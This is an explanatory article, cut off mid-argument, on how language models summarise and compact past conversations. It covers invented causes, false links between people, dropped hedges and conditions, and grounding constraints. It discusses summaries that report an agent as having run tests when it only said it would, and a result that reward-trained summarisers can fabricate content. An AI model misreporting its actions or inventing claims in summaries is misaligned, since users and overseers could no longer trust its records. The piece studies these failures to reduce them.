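# False links and unsupported claims in language models' summaries of past conversations, and the effect of grounding instructions

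## What happens when a language model replaces a conversation with a summary?

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. When a chat assistant appears to remember last month's conversation, other software has put that conversation, or a shorter version of it, in the model's input before the new question. *Compaction* replaces a long conversation or work history with a shorter text so that the model can continue within its input limit. A language model usually writes the shorter text, which may leave out things that mattered or contain things that nobody said. Some of these additions are *false links* (also called hallucinated associations), which are connections between events or people that the conversation does not support. One remedy is a *grounding constraint*, an instruction or rule that ties each statement in a summary to something identifiable in the original, such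 as the date of an event or the message that mentioned it.

### Why agents shorten their histories

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the maximum number a model can take in at once is its context window. This limit affects agents most. Agents are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests, such as opening a file or running a test. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues point out in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) that one user message can set off dozens of these calls, and the agent adds every reply, file and error message to its history. Once that history outgrows the window, the agent has to send the model something shorter. Agents often do so earlier because a model's reasoning gets worse as its input grows, an effect called context rot. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Compaction overview* gives the same two reasons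 for shortening the history.

Agents often store the full transcript on disk and could in principle summarise it afresh for every question, but this would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a coding session of 800,000 tokens using Claude Fable 5. Input costs $10 per million tokens and output $50 per million, so reading the history costs $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5, for a total of $13 per question. At about 65 tokens a second, writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes.

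Deployed agents summarise a conversation and carry the summary forward. Tirmazi and colleagues list six examples: Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google), OpenCode, Goose (Block) and Cursor. In all six, the summary replaces the full history in later calls, and each new summary builds on the previous one.

Codex is open source, so its procedure is easy to follow. When the token count crosses a threshold somewhat below the context window, Codex sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction, and the model's reply replaces the conversation. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction, which is to write a brief "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The summary should include progress and decisions so far, constraints and user preferences, remaining steps, and any critical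 data or references. The instruction does not require the model to date each statement or point to the message it came from.

Users can at least read this kind of summary. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes a form of compaction that runs on the company's servers and returns an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers cannot compare it with the original conversation.

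Some software selects from the history instead of summarising it. LangChain, a library for building agents, has a function that drops messages, for example the oldest first, and *CliffCompaction* (2026) describes a method that keeps verbatim excerpts and discards them after two compactions. Selection loses material, but every sentence it keeps was already in the history. A summary can contain words that never appeared there, which makes invented content possible but can also save space. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that for some sets of questions, a selecting method needs more space than a generating one to reach the same error, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Developers do not seem to have settled on a method, since *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found seven compaction strategies in the code of 13 open-source coding agents.

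### Running summaries, memory entries and consolidation

A *running summary* is one text that the model rewrites as the conversation goes on. If S(t) is the summary at step t, then

S(t+1) = model(S(t), new messages)

*Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this scheme for chatbots that talk with someone over several sessions. In its worked example, the old memory is that the bot enjoys walking and running. The next session reveals that the bot recently joined a gym, and the model writes a new memory from the old one and the new session. The model does not reread the messages behind S(t), so its only information about the earlier period is what S(t) contains, right or wrong. Details also tend to disappear with each pass, which Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls summarisation drift.

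*Extraction* produces many small records, whereas a running summary is a single text. The model turns the conversation into *memory entries*, short statements that software stores for later use. Du quotes one from an experiment with simulated townspeople: "Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm". When a new question arrives, the software adds the entries that best match it to the model's input. In *StructMem* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes entries about what happened and entries about how people and events relate, each with the time of the original utterance.

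*Consolidation* rewrites several memory entries, often from different dates, into one summary. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and a system may then record that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. The user never said so, but the inference is reasonable and more useful to an assistant than a list of three corrections. Systems also consolidate entries that have much less in common. The prompt in *RecMem* (2026) describes its input as messages "loosely related to one broad theme", possibly weeks apart, and calls for episodes that each show how one subtopic evolves over time, which presupposes that each subtopic did evolve.

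The *source* of a summary is the text that the summary stands for. With consolidation, the source can be either the entries given to the model or the conversation behind them. The choice matters to anyone checking the summary, because it can match the entries perfectly even when the entries are wrong about the conversation.

### An invented example: Ana and Ben

Here is an invented conversation. On 3 May Ana says she may leave the bakery. On 20 June she says she adopted a dog, and Ben says he might move to Lisbon. A model then produces this summary, also invented:

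> After leaving the bakery, Ana adopted a dog to cope, and she and Ben plan to move to Lisbon.

| Words in the summary | What Ana and Ben said | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "After leaving the bakery" | Ana may leave | Lost hedge: a possibility has become an event |
| "to cope" | Ana gave no reason for adopting the dog | Invented cause |
| "she and Ben plan to move to Lisbon" | Ben might move; Ana did not mention Lisbon | Invented joint plan |

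The summary also turns Ben's "might" into a plan. Almost the only accurate claim left is that Ana adopted a dog. The invented cause and the invented joint plan are false links. The claim that Ana has left drops a hedge, which makes it an unsupported claim about a single event. The invented cause depends on that claim, because otherwise Ana has nothing to cope with. Every name and place in the sentence comes from the conversation, and someone who has only the summary would find nothing odd in it.

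A *temporal anchor*, a grounding constraint that uses dates, would have the model write something like "On 20 June Ana said she had adopted a dog". A *source anchor* would add a quotation from her message or a pointer to it.

### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is *faithful* if the source supports what it states, whether or not the statement is true in the world. If Ana did leave the bakery on 1 June but never mentioned it to Ben, the summary would be right about her but unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this distinction for summaries of news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One model, summarising a BBC report on the contest for mayor of London, wrote that the election was in 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Under their definition, a summary can paraphrase the document or state anything a reader could infer from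 it and still be faithful.

Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four by machines and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained unsupported material, and when that material came from outside the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. The systems of 2020 were far weaker than present ones, so these rates are mostly of historical interest, but the definitions are still useful. Maynez and colleagues would accept an unsupported addition if it is true and improves the summary. That is defensible for news, where a model can draw on general knowledge about elections, but a model summarizing a conversation can't use general knowledge to work out why Ana got a dog.

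An unfaithful summary may contradict its source or add to it. "Ana adopted a cat" contradicts the conversation above, while "Ana adopted a dog to cope" adds to it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, call contradictions intrinsic and additions extrinsic, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes much the same usage to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. Maynez and colleagues (2020) instead called an error intrinsic if the model assembled it from material in the source, and extrinsic if the material came from elsewhere. The Lisbon plan is intrinsic by the 2020 definition because all its parts occur in the conversation, but extrinsic by the newer one because Ana said nothing that contradicts it. Since false links so often consist of real pieces in a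 wrong arrangement, the words "contradiction" and "addition" are safer.

### Entailment checks and model judges

Comparing summaries with conversations by hand is slow, and researchers have automated much of it. An *entailment check* uses a classifier, a model that can only choose among fixed answers, to decide whether one text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the version that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, a language model first splits the text under test into single claims. The program then cuts the source into pieces at five different sizes, at most 31 pieces in all, because the evidence for a claim may sit in one sentence or spread over a page. For every piece the classifier estimates how probable it is that the piece supports the claim and how probable it is that the piece contradicts it. The score of a claim is

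score(claim) = highest support probability − highest contradiction probability

with each maximum taken over all the pieces separately. A well-supported claim scores near 1 and a contradicted one below zero. If no piece bears on the claim either way, the score is close to zero, and Oukelmoun and colleagues treat the claim as an unsupported addition. "Ana adopted a dog" ought to score high, and "Ana plans to move to Lisbon" about zero. A single contradicted claim is enough to flag the whole text.

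A *model judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether the source supports a statement. It can work from the whole conversation at once and give reasons. Oukelmoun and colleagues say that judges may favour their own output or hallucinate in their verdicts, and that they cost more to run and give results that are hard for other researchers to reproduce.

Researchers also use model judges to mark a system's answers against reference answers, and two recent audits give very different impressions of how reliable the judges are. For *A-TMA* (2026), a person re-marked 100 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on whether an answer was acceptable in 93% of cases. Agreement fell to 80% when "partially correct" was a separate grade. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) gave a judge deliberately wrong answers, and it accepted up to 63% of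 them. The samples explain some of the gap, since *A-TMA* used ordinary system output, and a judge can do well on the errors systems usually make but still accept many answers that are wrong on purpose.

Either kind of checking yields a *hallucination rate*, the number of unsupported items divided by the number of items checked. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an item. If the whole summary about Ana and Ben is one item, the rate is 100%. If it is split into four claims (Ana left the bakery, she adopted a dog, she did it to cope, she and Ben plan to move to Lisbon), three are unsupported and the rate is 75%, and a finer split would give a different rate.

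### The LoCoMo conversations

Much of the research on conversational memory uses the same test set, LoCoMo. In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated its dialogues with language-model agents, gave each agent a persona and a timeline of life events, and had human annotators check and edit the results for consistency. Xu and colleagues use 10 of these conversations, which average 588 turns and 16,618 tokens, and *AMA* (2026) reports an average of 27.2 sessions per conversation. Both studies test systems on the same 1,540 questions: 841 that need a single fact, 282 that need facts from several places, 321 about time and 96 that draw on wider knowledge.

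These conversations are long for two people, but about sixty of them would fit into the million-token window of a current model such as Claude Fable 5. A system therefore doesn't need to compact them, and researchers do so to test the memory method. The small size makes the summaries easier to check, because a judge or a patient human can compare a summary with the entire source.

According to the paper's project page, the events in each speaker's scripted timeline are causally connected. A model that links two events in a summary may therefore correctly guess a cause that neither speaker mentioned. The link would be unfaithful to the conversation even though it is true in the speakers' fictional world.

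LoCoMo's answer key contains errors. penfieldlabs found that 99 of the 1,540 reference answers (6.4%) were wrong, and the annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 errors in a sample of 314 (about 6%), including wrong people and dates. These errors distort question-answering scores but do not affect studies that compare summaries directly with the dialogues, because those studies do not use the answer key.

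## What unsupported claims and false links do these summaries contain?

Real summaries contain much the same kinds of errors as the invented one about Ana and Ben. Researchers have studied these errors mostly in short chats, which are easy to check by hand. Many of the chats come from SAMSum, a collection of everyday text conversations that linguists made up, and DialogSum, a collection of real spoken dialogues.

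### Kinds of error

Some summaries contain claims that no speaker made. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a chat in which Alyssa mocks Fergie's version of the national anthem: "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it". The summary says that Alyssa likes it. In another dialogue, a speaker intends to vote for "Biden", and the summary gives the name as Joe Biden. The model added the first name from its general knowledge, which does no harm here. In a third, Jane proposes meeting at 4:30 instead of 5, but the summary says she wants to meet later.

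When a model mistakes one person for two, its summary can give a false cause. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes a chat in which Freddie asks "Nanna" whether she is coming to visit. Winnie answers that "Nanna has broken her leg" and that Freddie will have to visit her instead. Winnie and Nanna are the same person, but one model wrote "Winnie's Nanna has broken her leg". Another wrote, in effect, that Freddie wants to visit Winnie but must visit Nanna instead, because Nanna has broken her leg. This second summary makes the broken leg the reason Freddie can't see Winnie, when in the chat it is the reason Winnie can't travel.

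A summary can also put two people at the same event without evidence that they went together. In a LoCoMo conversation that Xu and colleagues use as a case study, StructMem stored two separate entries on 17 August 2023, one that Caroline had a blast at Pride fest the year before and one that Melanie enjoyed Pride fest "with the whole gang". Consolidation turned these into "their enjoyable time at Pride fest last year". Asked when the two had gone to a pride festival together, StructMem answered August 2022. LoCoMo's reference answer is 2022.

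Xu and colleagues present this as a success, and the link may well be true of the conversation, but the stored entries don't support it. The paper attributes the link to the word "their" in one of the entries, but none of the five entries it prints contains that word or places the festival in August. A simpler memory system without consolidation answered that the two had not gone together, which the entries don't support either.

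To find such bad links, Xu and colleagues gave their model judges a list of four faults: the past event is missing from the record, it is real but has no meaningful relation to the current events, the summary distorts it, or the summary assigns it to the wrong person. The instructions allow a judge to accept an accurately reported event if it shares a topic or a person with the current ones. A judge could therefore accept an invented cause such as "Ana adopted a dog to cope", which connects two events in one person's life, unless it treated the invented motive as a distortion.

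*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, *wrong linking*, for summaries that join the wrong items from the conversation. In its example, a recipe has roasted beets and potato salad, and a made-up summary turns these into "roasted potato and beet salad". The paper has a separate category for added explanations, such as a reason for a request when the speaker gave none, and the example of Ana's dog would belong there. A count of wrong links under this scheme would therefore miss many false causes.

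### Circumstantial inference

GPT-4, summarising a chat between Greg and Betsy, wrote that someone had to fetch "their son Johnny" from kindergarten, though neither of them calls Johnny a son. A reader can guess that he is their son, because Greg calls Betsy "honey" and the two seem to have set days for the kindergarten run. Ferracane and colleagues named this kind of error *circumstantial inference*, meaning that the conversation makes the claim plausible but contains no direct evidence for it.

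Ferracane and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Parents talking about their son Johnny, for example, don't tell each other that he is their son. A model that fills in such unstated details will often be right, and the researchers consider this reasonable in casual conversation. They see more at stake when a model concludes from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

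In their other example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. This guess could easily be wrong. Peyton has been asking for a video game, which may suggest a child, but adults play video games too, and Greg used the same word for Betsy. Someone reading the chat can weigh this evidence, but someone who sees only "Cameron's daughter Peyton" in a memory entry can't tell that the relationship was inferred.

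The study tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model. Both received a one-line request to summarise the dialogue, with no examples. The dialogues came from SAMSum and DialogSum. Earlier researchers had annotated older systems' summaries of the same dialogues, which allowed a comparison with BART, a much smaller model trained specifically for summarising. Two freelance linguists marked every passage in the new summaries that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. One of the paper's authors, also a linguist, then sorted the errors into types.

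About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inference made up roughly 38% of the errors by the two newer language models, compared with 1% of BART's. Logical errors, such as events in the wrong order, made up about 17% of the newer models' errors and more than half of BART's. Nearly all of BART's errors about people were mistakes over what a pronoun or noun referred to, whereas 58% of the newer models' errors about people credited a statement or action to the wrong person.

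The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because only one person assigned the types and the two linguists' markings overlapped only moderately (an F1 score of 67%). But this uncertainty can't explain a gap as large as the one between 38% and 1%. The gap suggests that better models made errors that were harder to notice, at least in 2023.

### Error rates in older and newer models

Wang and colleagues found that over 35% of chat summaries were inconsistent with their dialogues. This is the best-known figure for chats, but it describes models that are now long out of date. They collected five summaries of each of 150 SAMSum dialogues, one by a person and four by BART or models built on it. Two annotators checked each summary, and a third settled disagreements. The most common errors were about who did what to whom, followed by wrong details such as times and places.

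Three of the four systems were meant to improve on plain BART. They scored higher than BART on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary, but about 10 percentage points more of their summaries contained factual errors. The reference summaries also contained errors in 17% of cases, some of them typos.

Two studies from 2026 cover newer models. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, split each summary into single facts, and used a model judge to check every fact against the conversation. The judge found support for 96.4% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries overall. Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and human annotators checked the summaries for ten kinds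 of error.

| Study | Summaries by | Item counted | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BART and three variants | Whole summary | 36–50% |
| Ferracane and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | Whole summary | About 23% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Whole summary | 70.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5, everyday chats only | Single fact | 6.9% |

The last row uses SAMSum and DialogSum again, but its figure is not comparable with the 23% for GPT-4. If a share r of facts is unsupported and errors occur independently, the chance that a summary with n facts contains at least one error is

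1 − (1 − r)^n

With r = 6.9%, the chance of at least one error is 30% for a summary with five facts and 51% for one with ten. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both numbers. The summaries in this study averaged about 22 facts across all models and types of conversation. So GPT-5 could have a low error rate per fact and still make errors in a large share of its summaries, and the two studies don't show whether whole summaries have become more reliable since 2023.

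The 70.3% reflects a strict standard, since Ramnath and colleagues counted exaggerations, turns in the wrong order and any added explanations. Their prompt told the model to be faithful to the dialogue, so a general request for faithfulness did not prevent such errors. Without a comparison prompt, we can't tell whether it reduced them.

Of the 192 summaries, 20.8% stated as fact something that a speaker had only said. Ramnath and colleagues did not count this as hallucination, so the 70.3% excludes it, although one summary can contain both kinds of error. In the illustration, the assistant offers to look for a recipe, and the summary says it began looking. The distinction could matter for agents, because "the agent said it had run the tests" and "the agent ran the tests" call for different next steps.

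Everyday chats were the hardest conversations to summarize faithfully in the study by Zhou and colleagues, even though they were the shortest, averaging 215 tokens. The judge found support for 93.1% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries of chats and 98.2% in its summaries of meetings, although the meetings averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Length alone therefore does not explain the errors, and friends leave a lot unsaid when they talk, as Grice's principle would predict. Models that reason at length before answering were no more faithful. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, an open model, had 93.9% of its facts supported, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary version.

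### Dropped conditions in memory systems

None of these studies tested a memory system, but *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) did. One of its tests looks for the loss of a condition, an error that is easy to miss. In one example, an essay about a pet called Mochi implies that Mochi drags a catnip mouse into the laundry basket and naps on it after a five-minute laser-pointer chase. The stored memory kept the mouse, the basket and the nap but omitted the chase, so it presented the behaviour as a general habit.

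The test, Conditional-Facts, has an easy version and a hard version, with 100 questions each. Each question depends on a rule that a character does something only under a certain condition. A language model wrote the rule into a short essay with many unrelated facts about the same character. In the easy version, the whole rule is in one sentence, such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". The question is whether Sylas, who has just been meditating, would draw a map now. A system that stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps" would lead the answering model to wrongly say yes.

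The hard version spreads the rule over three sentences, with other material in between. One describes the behaviour, another the condition, and a third implies the connection. For example, Gideon paints tiny sailboats inside teacups. Childhood keepsakes sometimes make him nostalgic, and he paints "usually in those wistful, quiet moods". The essays are short, about 130 tokens in the easy version and 190 in the hard one, so a system has no need to shorten them.

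Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems: Mem0, which stores short facts; A-MEM, which writes longer linked notes; SimpleMem, which filters and compresses what it stores; and StructMem. Each system stored the essays and later retrieved memories for each question. A separate model, GPT-5-mini, answered from those memories. GPT-5-mini also served as the judge and classified each failure by going through the steps in order:

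1. If the store contains no trace of the fact, this is a storage error.
2. If a trace exists but has lost a critical detail, such as the condition, this is a summary error.
3. If the detail survived but the system did not retrieve the entry, this is a retrieval error.

Any remaining wrong answer is a reasoning error by the answering model, and these were rare on most tasks. To check the judge, Garg and colleagues hand-labelled 364 cases from all their tasks and systems: 150 correct, 106 retrieval errors, 56 storage errors and 52 summary errors. The judge agreed with 98.4% of the labels.

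On the hard version, the main errors in all four systems were summary errors, which either altered the message or removed details. StructMem did well on Conditional-Facts relative to its other results, but very badly on a task that required retrieving several compatible preferences at once, where Mem0 did well. Systems with longer memories generally scored higher on the hard version. Using a stronger language model to write memories usually didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. A baseline that stored every essay word for word had its best results on Conditional-Facts, as one would expect if summarising causes most of the errors there.

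Storage and summary errors are harder to tell apart than the judge's 98.4% suggests. One of the printed storage errors concerns Pixel, who watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill. The stored memory describes Pixel as often drawn to that spot. By the definitions above, this is a summary error, because the memory keeps a trace of the fact but loses the word "only".

A bigger problem with the hard version is that the expected answers treat the rule as strict, while the essays were not allowed to contain phrases such as "only when" or "unless" and express the connection with words like "usually". A memory that says Gideon usually paints when he is wistful matches the essay, but it supports at most a "probably" where the answer key has a definite yes. Some of the summary errors may therefore be faithful summaries of a vague text. This can't explain all the errors, because Mochi's memory left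 out the laser pointer, and a memory about another character, Thorne, left out the threshold at which he starts building automatons, a motivation of 8 out of 10.

Garg and colleagues attribute StructMem's strength at preserving conditions to its use of a knowledge graph, a network of entities with typed connections between them. But Xu and colleagues say their system, StructMem, stores timestamped entries in ordinary language, finds them by similarity of meaning, and avoids symbolic graph traversal. They also include a graph memory in their experiments as a rival. The scores may still be sound, since the test depends on what a system stores and retrieves, but they are poor evidence that graphs preserve conditions. The same overview lists SimpleMem as storing text verbatim, which seems inconsistent with the finding that all four systems compressed too much.

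### When an omission is an error

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone can't count as an unsupported claim. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of their summaries lacked at least one detail from the conversation and 29.7% skipped an entire turn. They classified these cases as incompleteness rather than hallucination, because what a summary should include depends on who will use it. Wang and colleagues likewise objected to an earlier classification that treated missing information as a factual error.

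An omission belongs in this section if the remaining words make a claim that the source does not support. If a summary of Ana and Ben's conversation leaves out Lisbon, readers will not learn about Ben's idea, but everything in the summary can still be true. Leaving out "may", as the invented summary does, creates an unsupported claim that Ana has already left the bakery.

By this standard, some of the summary errors in *MemFail* only omit information. Garg and colleagues give the example that a system might store "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" as "allergic to peanuts". Omitting the severity could be fatal, but the source fully supports the shorter version.

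Dropped conditions are harder to classify, because ordinary sentences about habits do not specify how general they are. "Mochi naps on a catnip mouse in the laundry basket" is true if it means that Mochi sometimes does this, and an entailment check might well accept it. But most people would take it to mean that Mochi does it regularly, whatever happened beforehand, which the essay does not support. This ambiguity seems to have affected the answering model's answers. In the three summary errors that Garg and colleagues print, it answered "Probably not", "Maybe" and "Very likely" to questions that had a definite yes or no answer, and never gave the confident wrong answer that the test was designed to provoke.

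## Why does the summarising step create these errors?

To summarise a conversation, a memory system extracts facts, looks up older ones and rewrites them together. Unsupported claims can enter at each step. StructMem, the system that merged Caroline's and Melanie's memories of Pride fest, is convenient to study because Xu and colleagues published its prompts in full.

### How StructMem writes a summary

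1. For each message, a language model writes factual entries about what happened and relational entries about how the speakers respond to each other. StructMem stores every entry with the time of the message and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text.
2. New entries collect in a buffer. Once they span more than an hour, StructMem sorts them by time and starts a consolidation.
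3. StructMem joins the text of all the buffered entries, computes a single embedding for the whole, and retrieves the 15 older entries whose embeddings are most similar to it. It then adds every entry that has the same timestamp as one of those 15.
4. The model rewrites the buffered and retrieved entries as one summary of 200 to 350 words. It works from the entries and does not see the original messages.

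StructMem keeps the entries alongside the summaries. When a question arrives, it gives the answering model 60 entries and five summaries. The experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the language model.

In the prompts' sample dialogues, messages are at least a second apart, so entries with the same timestamp normally come from the same message. If Alice tells Bob that she had the same trouble finding work last year, one entry may record her job search and another her sympathy for Bob, and their shared timestamp links them.

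The timestamp shows when someone sent a message, which can be long after the event the message describes. This probably explains why StructMem dated Pride fest to August 2022. The answering model has to convert relative dates using the timestamp, and it had an entry from 17 August 2023 with the words "last year".

### Similar entries may be unrelated

StructMem compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity:

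cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is close to 1 if the embeddings point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts are about similar things. It is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't show that one event caused the other. *KITE* (2026) makes the related point that ranking memories by similarity does not establish that they meet the conditions in a question.

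Suppose StructMem had processed the conversation between Ana and Ben. On 20 June the buffer would contain entries about Ana's new dog and Ben's idea of moving to Lisbon. The older entry "Ana may leave the bakery" also concerns a change in Ana's life, so it would probably score fairly high. But StructMem would retrieve it even with a low score, because it takes the 15 highest-scoring entries, the paper mentions no minimum score, and Ana and Ben have only a few older entries.

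A longer history offers better matches, but the search uses one embedding for everything in the buffer, so an older entry can rank high because it resembles the conversation in general. The ranking does not show which current events, if any, the entry relates to.

The synthesis prompt then presents the retrieved entries under the heading "Related Temporal Context (from other time periods)", although no person or model has yet judged whether they are related. The model can still leave them out, because it is instructed to include older events only if they add "meaningful context". Irrelevant memories can also do harm later, when an assistant answers a question. For example, a note about a user's health might influence an answer about money. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this *cross-domain leakage*.

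False links can also arise without a similarity search. Caroline's and Melanie's Pride fest entries came from the same day, so they were presumably in the same buffer. Xu and colleagues say the link arose partly because the entries were next to each other in time order.

Many memory systems besides StructMem use similarity search. According to *T-Mem* (2026), the prevailing conversational memory systems all use the same similarity-based approach to retrieval. They differ more in what they do with the results. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes RMM, which also retrieves the most similar memories but has a model decide whether to merge them.

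Some prompts set stricter conditions. *PSD* (2026) allows an update only if two entries clearly refer to the same fact, event, state or plan, and it forbids merging entries "just because they are topically related". *H-Mem* (2026) requires the same subject, the same relation and at least two source events, and it allows many entries to stay unmerged. Under the *H-Mem* rules, a model could not merge Caroline's festival with Melanie's, because the subjects differ, or Ana's job with her dog, because the relations differ.

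Such rules would also block many true links between different events, which StructMem is designed to find. Xu and colleagues describe its summaries as "relational hypotheses" that create information found in no single entry. This is a reasonable aim, but StructMem writes the hypotheses as ordinary narrative. The answering model later receives them as "session summaries", with nothing to distinguish a hypothesis from something a speaker said, and has to answer solely from the evidence in its memories.

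*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that learn from past tasks can make errors in a similar way, by pooling unrelated experiences before drawing a general lesson.

### Inferences in the extraction prompts

Under the prompt for factual entries, the model must extract "all possible facts" and must not skip anything because it seems minor. Each fact has to make sense on its own, so the model must fill in some context. When John asks Tim where he will stay and Tim answers "In Galway", the sample entry is "Tim will stay in Galway", which the dialogue fully supports.

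Other instructions go further. The model should infer implied information when it is "clearly supported", may infer a general pattern from several related items, and has to keep these inferences as separate entries. Some of the prompt's own sample entries contain details that the speakers never gave:

| Sample message | Sample entry | Added detail |
|---|---|---|
| Tim is reading "The Name of the Wind" by Patrick Rothfuss | "Tim is reading a fantasy novel." | The genre |
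| Tim will add Barcelona to "my list" | Tim has "a travel list" | The kind of list |
| John held a benefit basketball game; the attached image shows a court with players and audience | John held the game "at a basketball court with players and audience" | That the image shows this game |

All of these entries are probably true. Identifying the novel's genre takes outside knowledge, as does adding "Joe" to "Biden", which one model did. John never states the small link that the basketball entry makes between an event and a picture. The output format has one field for the message number and one for the fact, but none to mark an inference, so "Tim is reading a fantasy novel" looks exactly like something Tim said.

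The prompt for relational entries even supplies a motive. It instructs the model to skip "Alice said she's been painting", because that is only a fact, but to extract "Alice, in turn, shared her painting as a way of connecting". Alice may have had that purpose, or she may just have felt like talking about painting. The model should also write "both" when two people express similar views or bond over shared experiences. This keeps entries compact, but it could turn two separate remarks into a joint one, much as the invented summary gave Ana a share in Ben's plan.

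### Causes in the synthesis prompt

Xu and colleagues describe the relational entries as capturing "causal influences", but the prompt for them covers praise, support, gratitude, questions and agreement. Neither that prompt nor the factual one mentions causes. Some entries will still contain a cause because a speaker stated one. If no speaker did, the model that writes the summary has to work out the cause itself.

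The synthesis prompt requires the model to highlight causal relationships, as well as to organise the content chronologically and preserve "psychological changes". The prompt's example of a causal relationship, "X happened, which gave Y the courage to do Z", is a claim about Y's state of mind, just like "Ana adopted a dog to cope". The prompt doesn't limit the model to causes that a speaker mentioned or forbid invention, whereas the *H-Mem* prompt includes "Do NOT invent facts".

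The model also has to work older events into the narrative rather than append them separately. A list can keep two events apart, but a story has to join them, usually with words that are ambiguous. "After leaving the bakery, Ana adopted a dog" gives the order of events, but many readers will also take it as an explanation. Other instructions work against this ambiguity by calling for specific times and concrete connections.

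Experiments with other texts suggest that asking a model for causes could lead to false links. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) found that models inferred causes well when a story told events in causal order, and that they used general knowledge as a shortcut. Both tendencies would make the false link about Ana more likely, because the bakery comes before the dog and people sometimes get pets after an upheaval.

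Models also tend to supply what a prompt asks for even when the source doesn't contain it. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked models to summarise the information in a set of documents about a topic the documents didn't cover. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a summary anyway about 79% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44% of the time. These models are old, but gpt-4o-mini belongs to the same generation, so the result is relevant to StructMem. However, Belem and colleagues did not test requests for causes.

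### What Xu and colleagues measured

The evidence that the prompts cause these errors comes mostly from the prompts' wording. Xu and colleagues did measure extraction errors, and their three model judges found hallucinated information in an average of 2.36% of entries. But the judges' instructions allow anything a reader could reasonably infer from the message, so an entry like the one about the fantasy novel would probably pass. The low rate shows that outright fabrication is rare at this step, but not how many entries are unmarked inferences.

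Xu and colleagues also varied the number of older entries that the search retrieves. StructMem answered 75.71% of the 1,540 LoCoMo questions correctly with none, 76.82% with 15 and 76.23% with 20. That is 17 more correct answers with 15 entries than with none, and nine fewer with 20 than with 15. Differences this small could be chance. Xu and colleagues did not report how the number of false links changes as the search retrieves more entries.

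The researchers removed the instructions to cite timestamps and focus on concrete connections from the synthesis prompt, and all three judges then found a larger share of spurious links. Judging by the paper's description, both versions of the prompt kept the request for causal relationships, so the effect of that request is unknown. The judges also looked only for links to retrieved entries. If the two Pride fest entries were in the same buffer, the judges would not have counted the link between them.

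### Rewarding a summary for later answers

Training may also cause fabrication. Some developers train the summarising model with reinforcement learning, which gives each output a reward and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. An obvious reward is how well the summary serves later tasks. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reward allows the model to fabricate.

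Let C be the conversation so far, S the summary and Y whatever later tasks will need, such as the answers to future questions. The reward they examine is *predictive sufficiency*:

predictive sufficiency = −H(Y | S)

Here H(Y | S) is the entropy of Y given S, a measure of how uncertain the answers still are to someone who has read the summary. Jeong and colleagues prove that an agent with the summary can do nearly as well as one with the full history if the summary loses little information about Y. The proof assumes that:

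- future rewards and events depend on the history only through Y and the agent's actions
- the summarising model cannot see Y
- the agent acts only on the summary and the latest message.

Their Lemma 1, "The Hallucination Failure Mode", is about what happens when this is the only reward. It concerns a model that writes summaries with some randomness and within a length limit. It also assumes that many different histories lead to the same Y, and the supporting argument adds that Y takes up far less space than the summary has. Suppose that the summary consists of a part S₁, which comes from the conversation and bears on the answers, and a part S₂, which the model made up to fit S₁ without drawing on anything else in the conversation. Then

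H(Y | S₁, S₂) = H(Y | S₁)

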